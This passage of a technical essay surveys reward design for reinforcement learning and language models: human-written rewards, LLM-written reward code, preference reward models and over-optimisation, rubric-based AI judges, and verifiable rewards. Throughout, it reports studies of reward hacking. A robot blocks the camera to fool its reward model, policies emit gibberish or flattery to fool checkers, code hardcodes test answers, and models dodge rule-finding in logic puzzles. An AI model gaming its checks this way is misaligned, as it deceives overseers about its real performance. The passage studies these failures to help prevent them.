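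Every available algorithm could learn from the designer's measure alone, so nobody needed to shape the reward, but 97% of participants did. They tried an average of 4.1 different rewards each.

Many of the submitted rewards did not describe the task correctly. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards had a best policy that performed as well as the designer wanted, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

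One expert reasoned that it is best for the agent to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty. The expert therefore set the reward at 1 for neither, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty, and −1 for both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number seems sensible on its own.

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, as it is in opposite corners of the four-by-four grid this expert used. A successful trip goes like this:

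- The agent walks to the food without getting thirsty, earning 9 × 0.3 = 2.7.
- It eats for nine steps, which is the average before thirst returns, and earns 9.
- Thirst returns during its next meal, which costs 0.35.
- It walks back thirsty, which costs 9, and earns 0.3 for a drink.

The total is 2.65 for 29 steps. An agent that stays at the water and never gets thirsty earns 29 × 0.3 = 8.7 in the same time. Even if it could get thirsty between drinks, it would earn about 5.3. Most trips go worse than this one, because the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food before it gets thirsty.

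The distance matters because the agent is more likely to get thirsty on a longer walk. A second expert gave the agent 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, 1 for being neither and −0.05 for being both. The table gives the average reward per step under each expert's function. It assumes that an agent that keeps drinking never gets thirsty, and that an agent walking to the food turns back as soon as it gets thirsty.

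| Reward for being hungry but not thirsty | Stay at the water | Seek food 3 steps away | Seek food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (first expert) | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 (second expert) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The second expert's reward works when the food is close and fails when it is far away, as Booth and colleagues also found. Someone who tested it only with the food close by would see the agent eat regularly and might conclude that the reward was correct. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found avoids this problem by giving a small penalty for every step the agent spends hungry. Drinking reduces the penalty, but the agent gets a positive reward only by eating.

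In the sessions, 83% of the experts chose reward values by comparing how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards. The mistake is easy to make because people usually rate things one at a time, whereas an agent maximizes the sum of its rewards.

The experts also tended to tune their rewards to their chosen algorithm or settings. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had rejected an earlier reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

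This test counts overfitting fairly generously, because it gives each rejected reward three chances to beat the submitted one and ignores the algorithm and settings the expert chose. Some experts may have picked the right reward for their own setup, and others may have picked badly. The figure of 15 out of 22 therefore shows that the submitted rewards often didn't carry over to other learners, but not that the experts gained anything in their own setups by choosing them.

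The study has other limits. It used a single small grid world in which everyone knew the true measure of success, whereas on many real tasks nobody has written one down. Most of the participants were students, and they had only an hour. Professionals with months to work would probably notice an agent that only drank, but they would also face far more complicated tasks, where a faulty reward is harder to recognize.

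### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. Eureka, a 2023 system, gives a language model a task description and the simulator's code, and prompts it to write several reward functions as short programs. The system trains an agent on each function, keeps the best function, and gives the language model data on how each term in the reward behaved during training. The model then writes improved versions, and the cycle repeats. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rapid progress since then, including methods that refine reward code without retraining an agent each time and others that write it from videos of a task.

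These models tend to be told to write rewards that help an agent learn, not rewards that measure success. *MLREF* (2026), for example, prompts the model for a reward function that "will help the agent learn the task described in text". The resulting reward is usually a sum of outcomes and hints, like the rewards engineers write by hand.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) added a step in which the model reviews the trained agent's behavior. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to break a task into subtasks and write a reward term for each. After training, the system examines images of the agent's attempts, scores each subtask, explains what went wrong and revises the code. The researchers compared it with Eureka and with human-written rewards on 12 simulated tabletop tasks and four harder simulated humanoid tasks.

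| Source of the reward | Success, tabletop tasks | Success, humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 90% | 42% |
| Eureka | 87% | 52% |
| Dense reward written by people | 74% | Under 10% |
| Reward for success only | 17% | 0% |

Language models wrote much better rewards than the human experts had, at least for this learner. On the humanoid tasks, watching the agent didn't raise the success rate, but it changed how the agent succeeded. In one task, the humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact. It threw the package when trained with Eureka's reward, and leaned on it with its torso when trained with the new system's early rewards. GPT-5 detected that the hands were barely touching the package and rewrote the code to reward progress towards the target only when both hands were in contact. Scores for following the instructions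 rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

Those scores came from another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, which rated videos of the trained agents. The new system uses similar visual judgement to choose its rewards, which gave it an advantage over Eureka on this measure. The change from leaning to pushing with both hands is more convincing than the exact scores, because a person can see it in the video.

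Automation helps with the most common human error in Booth and colleagues' study, which was writing a reward that makes drinking forever the best policy. A language model can make the same error, but a system that trains the agent and monitors its behaviour has a good chance of detecting it. The system can still miss the error if it tests only layouts where the food is close to the water.

The method still depends on a particular learner by design. Lee and colleagues base their definition of reward design on the optimal reward problem and treat the learning algorithm as fixed. On the humanoid tasks, the system tries eight rewards in each of five rounds, or 40 in all, and keeps whichever works best with that algorithm and its settings. The experts tried about four each. A larger search finds better rewards, but it can also tailor them more closely to one learner. This suits an engineer who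 will use that learner, but one who later switches algorithms, or trains for much longer, may have to repeat the search.

The search also takes a lot of computation, because every candidate needs its own training run. In tests on two of the tasks, cutting the number of candidates from eight per round to one reduced the average success rate from 100% to 20%. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce the need for search and human feedback by having the language model write simpler rewards for short stages of a task. But dividing a task into stages can create new conflicts between them. When Lee and colleagues' humanoid had to catch a basketball and throw it into a hoop, the rewards for catching the ball discouraged it from trying to throw.

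## Reward models learned from human and AI judgements

The rewards for walking, racing and pushing boxes depend on quantities that a program can measure, such as speed or distance. Nobody has a formula for how helpful a reply is, or how well a summary captures an article. But people can read two replies and say which is better, so engineers collect many such judgements and train a reward model to predict them.

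Asking people to judge every answer during training would take too long. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a language model to reason at length, using 512 answers in each training step. A person who spent a minute on each answer would need eight and a half hours for one step, and a run can last thousands of steps. A reward model is faster even than the policy, because it scores a complete answer in one pass through the network, while the policy has to write the answer piece by piece (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026).

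### From comparisons to a score

Training a reward model usually starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person, or another AI model, picks the better answer in each pair. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that A wins is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the model to make the choices in the data more probable, typically by minimising −log P, where P is the predicted probability that the winning answer would win. If the model scored the winner higher by 1, this penalty is 0.31. If it scored the winner lower by 1, the penalty is 1.31, and the model changes more. Engineers then freeze the model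 and use its score as the reward.

Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change any of the model's predictions, so a score of 3 is neither good nor bad by itself. This isn't a problem when the policy learns from how each answer's score compares with those of other answers to the same prompt.

The formula also assumes that one number per answer can explain everybody's choices. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 88% of the time. Real choices may not fit this pattern, for instance if people prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its tone. The policy also receives the same reward whether a prediction of 73% reflects people who are all slightly unsure or a population in which 27% firmly disagree with the rest.

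Christiano, Leike and colleagues helped to establish the method in 2017 with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites an early warning from OpenAI's account of that work, also published in 2017. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead positioned itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model.

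In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to general instructions with InstructGPT. The company first trained a language model to imitate answers written by people, then trained it further using scores from a reward model. The prompts covered a broad range of tasks, and a program could not have graded most of them.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model learns from comparisons between answers that an earlier policy wrote. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like those in the comparisons, and the reward model's predictions become less reliable. Training also favours answers that the reward model overrates. Eventually, the predicted score can keep rising while the true quality falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. The success detectors that taught robots to open the wrong drawer had a similar weakness.

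Measuring this properly would require people to judge new answers throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model, with 6 billion adjustable weights, in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised policies against the small models and recorded the scores from both the small and large models.

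They optimised using reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n answers, without any further training, and the one with the highest predicted score is the output. They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two policies produce every answer with the same probability and grows as they diverge. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

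If d is the square root of this divergence, the true score followed

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Under the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

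More data and larger reward models both raised the true score a policy could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones but did not over-optimise more.

Engineers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the true score at any given distance from the starting point, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

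Random error in the scores explains part of the pattern. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error both follow bell curves with the same spread. Answers that score 4 points above average are then, on average, only 2 points better than average, and error accounts for the other 2 points. But under these assumptions true quality would still rise with the score, just more slowly, so the fall that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause, such as errors that are much larger for unfamiliar answers.

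Overoptimization also occurs in some newer methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the benefit depends on the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in their simplified model the comparisons provide no information about any other answers, so the policy can do no better than picking the best of those 2M. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N answers is on average no more than √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 3.7 for a thousand answers and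 5.3 for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), judged by a 70-billion-weight model instead of people. For each M, they found the best true score that best-of-n could reach. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these scores, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained 57.1%. The evidence that returns diminish sharply is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The theory also suggests how far to let the policy move, since the best KL divergence grows only with log M. They have not yet tested the theory with human judges or by training a policy with reinforcement learning.

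### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A reward model is a *proxy*, a substitute for what the designer wants. Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that a change of policy can raise the return under one function and lower it under the other.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking, as long as cleaning each room is all or nothing.

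This second proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the bedroom, which is worth 1 both to the owner and under the proxy. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. On average, it is worth 1.9 to the owner but 0.9 under the proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The theorem shows that this almost always happens. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions, that the agent can reach every state, and that rewards depend only on the current step. The set of policies being considered must also contain an *open set*, which roughly means some policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. Under these conditions, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same return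 and so is useless for training.

The reason is that a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Each reward function therefore has a direction in the space of these frequencies in which return rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises return under one and lowers it under the other, and an open set of policies allows every small change. Potential-based shaping is safe by this standard because it doesn't change how policies rank.

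Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible doesn't help, because the set of those policies also contains an open set. The same is true of policies that act with only slight randomness. But if a set of policies is finite, such as all those that never act at random, and at least two of them behave differently, then every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither useless nor identical in its ranking.

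Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim that they are hackable is persuasive, since a reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons is very unlikely to rank every possible policy correctly. But the theorem doesn't show that optimizing them is unsafe. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference between them is tiny and training would never move from one to the other. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality improved considerably before it fell. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable reward often isn't hacked in practice. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy before release.

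The theorem also may not apply to language models, for a technical reason. Any network has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so changing the weights can't produce every small change in behaviour independently. The set of policies the network can represent therefore probably contains no open set, and Skalse and colleagues found that the theorem's conclusion holds for some such sets but not others.

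### Helpfulness and safety in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used automatic checks to reward reasoning in mathematics and code because its engineers had found neural reward models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Most everyday requests can't be checked automatically, so the engineers trained two reward models for those requests.

The engineers trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order so that any preference for the first answer would tend to cancel out. The engineers averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also kept the lengths of winning and losing answers comparable across the whole dataset. Otherwise the reward model could have learned to favour longer answers, and the policy could have earned reward by padding.

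The safety model learned from individual answers labelled safe or unsafe, rather than from pairs, using 106,000 prompts. It scores everything the policy writes, including its reasoning, since harmful material could appear anywhere. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and the corresponding model scores the response.

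Even with these precautions, the engineers found that using the preference-based rewards for too long could lead to reward hacking. They therefore used these rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning. In their example run, the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

That is good practical evidence that a rising reward can hide a drop in performance, but it tests the reward model only indirectly. A policy could get worse at programming contests while its everyday answers really became more helpful. It is also unclear how closely the helpfulness model tracks human opinion, because another AI model supplied the judgements. Limiting the number of steps works in either case, much like the early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but engineers have to find the right limit by watching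 a measure other than the reward.

### Scoring each step of the reasoning

A single score for a long answer makes credit assignment difficult. A *process reward model* instead scores every step, which makes the reward dense. In the version that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, a step's reward is the log probability that the step is correct. The textbook warns that a policy may learn to write plausible steps instead of valid ones.

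Step scores are also expensive. Process reward models normally need training data in which somebody has marked each step, according to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which tries to do without these labels.

Engineers usually combine the scores by adding them up, so extra steps can outweigh a serious error. Suppose a solution has two good steps that score 0.9 each and a fatal error that scores −0.8, for a total of 1.0. Ten more harmless steps at 0.9 each would raise the total to 10, although the answer would still be wrong. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that language models exploited this by writing preliminary thoughts, which scored well, and never solving the problem. Giving an agent on a bicycle a bonus for each approach to the goal makes the same mistake.

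Their remedy is to value a solution by its worst step, so the example scores −0.8 however much padding it contains. The results for the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks were as follows.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| Step scores, added up | About 30%, after training collapsed |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores, worst step counts | 49.3% |
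| Worst step, plus known answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

On one of the benchmarks, training with the worst-step method took about 30% as many steps as training on final answers to reach the same accuracy. Faster learning is what one would hope for from a dense reward. The combined method's lead is less secure, because nearly all of it comes from one benchmark, where it scored 82.5% against 60%. It also came first with two other starting models, by smaller margins.

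Using step scores alone still eventually led to reward hacking. At around step 270, the policy began to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without access to what follows, so it gave these replies high scores. The average of 49.3% comes from the best version saved during training, so it doesn't reflect this decline. Checking replies against known answers for some of the problems prevented the decline, since "Thank you" never matches the answer.

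A newer result suggests using step scores only at the start of training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a language model to edit film trailers using software tools. One AI model scored each action, and automatic checks, another AI model, or both separately scored the finished work. The step scores kept a constant weight in one version of training, while in another their weight fell to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 updates.

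| Reward | Overall score | Score on the longest type of task |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.284 | 0.152 |
| Finished work only | 0.413 | 0.201 |
| Step scores that fade out | 0.447 | 0.293 |

At first, the step scores taught the model to inspect the footage and use its tools better. When their weight was held constant, the model later began to reason at excessive length and repeat tool calls, which raised its step scores while it completed fewer tasks. On three of the four types of task, it ended up worse than when trained without step scores. It did better on the longest type, which involves sound and transitions and took more than 60 turns on average, but its score of 0.239 was still below that of the version that faded the step scores out.

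This fits the view of step scores as hints. Once the policy can sometimes finish the task, the final score is informative enough, and the hints mostly give the policy something to exploit. The result comes from 81 test tasks. Only 26 were of the longest type, and an AI model judged the finished work in those. Step scores can also remain useful after the policy starts finishing tasks. On data-analysis tasks, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) found that a model trained with step scores kept improving after a model trained only on outcomes had stopped.

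### AI judges with written rubrics

Preference models give a score without a reason, which makes their mistakes hard to find. Engineers increasingly write down what a good answer should contain and have a language model check each item. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method for medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. In one version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a common error 0.9.

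Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria and one of each other kind, with weights that add up to 3.9. An answer that misses one essential criterion but meets all the others scores 2.9/3.9, or 0.74. If the missed criterion was advice to call an ambulance, most doctors would give the answer a much lower mark.

The version that worked best avoids this arithmetic by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors, it improved results by up to 31% over a judge with no rubric. But the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers in both training and the test, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what that judge accepts. A 7% improvement on a multiple-choice science test is smaller but harder to attribute to the judge.

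Later work from the same company, Scale AI, gives reason to worry about that judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they had three leading AI models check the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

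| Judge used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Both judges made similar mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, assumed it had said something it only implied, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the right claim.

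Growth in these errors is more worrying than their initial level. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines hacking as growth in the bias. A judge that overrates every answer by the same amount does no damage. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore looks for a widening gap between the training judge and a stronger one, and ignores any constant difference.

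A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the original policy's on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

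The likely cause is that listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. In the rubrics the researchers examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% checked that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. During training, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The researchers didn't test whether changing the weights would prevent this, and they ran each training setup only once. AI models also supplied all the verdicts, though they agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

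## Verifiable rewards for language models

When a program can check a language model's answers, engineers can base the reward on that check, without a learned judge or a rubric. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues named this approach *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) in *Tülu 3* (2024). Others had already used it to train language models on mathematics, but Lambert and colleagues made it one stage in training a general-purpose assistant.

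The reward was 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The roughly 30,000 prompts included school-level word problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH), and instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. For the word problems, the checker took the last number in the answer and compared it with the known solution.

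The gains were modest. A model with 8 billion weights rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, while one with 70 billion weights stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. Adding a reward model's score to the check worked less well than the check alone and seemed mainly to add noise.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported much larger gains from equally simple checks. *DeepSeek-R1* describes R1-Zero, which the company trained from a pretrained base model without first showing it examples of good answers. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted terms. The accuracy term depended on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known one, or whether code passed its test cases. The format term rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer.

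Besides the risk of reward hacking, the engineers avoided using a neural reward model on these tasks because retraining it would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the training process. Both problems grow with the scale of training. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, so the checks had to grade about 5.3 million answers.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the human competitors' average. Using the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH collection, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

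R1-Zero's reward did not specify how to reason. During training, though, the model's answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times more common. The engineers had left out human-written reasoning at the start because they suspected it would limit what the model tried. R1-Zero's habit of rechecking its work resembles the wiggle a robot discovered when it was rewarded only for plugging in a cable.

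Memorised answers could explain some of the improvement, since the contest took place before the base model's training data ended in July 2024, but they probably don't explain most of it. DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that followed, scored 78.8% on a Chinese olympiad held after that date, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, an assistant built on the same base.

### Learning from a group of answers

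DeepSeek's method of comparing each answer with others to the same question is called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). If an answer earns reward r, its *advantage* is

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each question. Suppose 4 are right and earn 1, and 12 are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58.

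If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87 and that of each wrong answer is −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training also reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution, just as it would reinforce a blunder in a game the agent won.

The model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, and such groups are common on very hard and very easy problems. If each answer has a 1% chance of being right, all 16 answers in a group will be wrong about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶).

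| Chance that an answer is right | Groups of 16 with identical rewards | Groups that teach something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| 50% | Almost none | Almost all |
| 90% | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| 99% | 85.1% | 14.9% |

R1-Zero could learn from such a sparse reward because its pretrained base already solved 15.6% of the contest problems. If it had that chance of solving each problem, only about 7% of groups of answers would contain no correct one.

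Engineers can also choose problems of suitable difficulty, or discard groups in which every answer earned the same reward. Writing more answers per question helps with hard problems. At a success rate of 1%, going from 16 answers to 64 lowers the share of groups with no success from 85% to 53%, but takes four times the work.

The right difficulty changes as the model improves. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a task so easy that rewards for correct outcomes reached their maximum within a few steps, leaving almost nothing more to learn from. But a model can still learn when its initial rewards are low. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that code meets its specification. Training raised the model's average reward on held-out tasks from 0.022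 to 0.539. The reward on training tasks reached 0.752, a sign that the model had partly overfitted to them.

Pretraining matters so much that it is hard to tell what a model has learned from a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse.

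Researchers still disagree about the cause. The test problems may have been in the Qwen model's earlier training data, since it could complete 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Alternatively, a detail of the training algorithm may have strengthened the model's existing tendency to reason in code. Either way, a gain by this model on an old test is weak evidence that the reward taught it mathematics. The problem affects much of the field, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

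### How reliable the checks are

A verifiable reward means that an answer passed an automatic check, not that it was proved right. Verma values such checks partly because engineers know exactly what computation produces the reward and can work out what it encourages. This is an advantage over a reward model, though the computation can still give the wrong result.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on mathematics answers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% in one of the harder problem collections. A checker may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or 0.5π with 90°. The collections contained only short answers, and most had been chosen because they were easy to check. The checkers also rejected more correct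 answers from stronger models, which solved problems whose answers were harder to match.

One remedy is to have a language model recheck the rejected answers. When a small general-purpose model did this, the trained policy's average score on six mathematics tests, graded by a rule-based checker, rose from 55.1% to 58.3%. The gain was smaller when GPT-4o graded the tests, from 58.4% to 60.4%.

Huang and colleagues then trained the second checker specifically to check answers. It became more accurate on a fixed set of answers, recognising 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%. But it failed as a source of reward. After about 450 rounds of training, the reward rose sharply while the policy's real accuracy fell. The policy had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or a long string of gibberish, which the checker accepted as correct.

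Checkers that wrote out their reasoning before deciding were the easiest to fool. When an answer began with a claim that it was correct, the specially trained checker was fooled 35% of the time, up from 22% before that training. Two checkers that gave a verdict without any reasoning were fooled by the main tricks about 1% of the time or less.

Rule-based answer checkers tend to reject correct answers, whereas tests of computer code tend to accept incorrect programs. Suppose a task asks for a program that finds the largest number in a list, and the tests use two lists whose largest numbers are 7 and 12. A program that just returns stored answers for those two lists passes without solving the task. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns that checks which run only visible tests, or which rely on whatever a program prints, can reward code of this kind. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey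 looked for such gaps in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a code change that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shortcut in logic puzzles. A model sees several trains and must state a rule that predicts their direction, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often listed each train's direction instead of finding a rule, while older models without such training did not. Those models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the reward caused the shortcut. A training experiment provides stronger evidence. With the weak checker, the policy's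 measured reward kept rising after about 250 steps while its true performance stalled. With a checker that also tested each answer on a logically equivalent puzzle, measured reward and true performance did not diverge.

Instructions with checkable constraints have the same weakness. A model asked for a 200-word letter of complaint can satisfy a word counter with 200 words about anything. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), earlier projects added a preference model or a language-model judge to check that the answer also did what the user asked. This requires the extra memory and computation that a simple check avoids.

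These problems apply even to the strictest checks. A compiler doesn't check whether a program does what it was meant to do, and a proof checker certifies a formal statement without establishing that the statement captures the original problem. An audit of five collections of formal problems found some statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. Gupta and Joshi cite a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal which concludes that verifiable rewards practically eliminate reward hacking, because a policy can't get a false pass from a compiler or a proof checker. That is mostly right about the tools themselves, but a policy can still pass their checks without solving the intended problem.

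### Which errors do damage

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two rival views of how much these errors matter. One is that training with verifiable rewards works even when the checker is fairly unreliable, and that any hacking comes from habits the model already had. The other is that training amplifies hacking. Gupta and Joshi argue convincingly that most of the conflicting results concern different kinds of error.

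Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a fraction b of right ones, at random. If each accepted answer earns 1, right answers earn on average 1 − a − b more than wrong ones. As long as this gap is positive, training still favours right answers, but more slowly. If the checker flips 40% of its verdicts, the gap is 0.2. In one experiment with that much error, a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. At 50% the gap is zero, and the model learned nothing. Tolerance varies between models, and a Llama model's training collapsed when only 30% of verdicts were flipped.

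A policy can learn to cause systematic errors in the checker, but not random ones. In another experiment, researchers built a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy trained with it ended with an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The frequency of an error at the start of training therefore doesn't reliably predict the damage, because a rare error can become common once the policy finds it but does no harm if the policy never does. Faulty tests in one set of simple programming problems raised the measured reward but left accuracy on other problems unchanged, even after 800 steps.

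Policies can also learn to avoid wrongful rejections. When researchers made a checker reject correct answers in English, the policy began answering in Chinese.

These results support DeepSeek's decision to use rules for reasoning tasks. Rules mostly err by rejecting right answers, which leaves some good work unrewarded but doesn't reward bad work. In a programming experiment with a gap of 0.3 in both cases, a policy whose checker mostly rejected right answers scored 16.0, and one whose checker mostly accepted wrong answers scored 14.6. With a checker that made no errors, the score was 20.8.

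### Rewards for format, length and language

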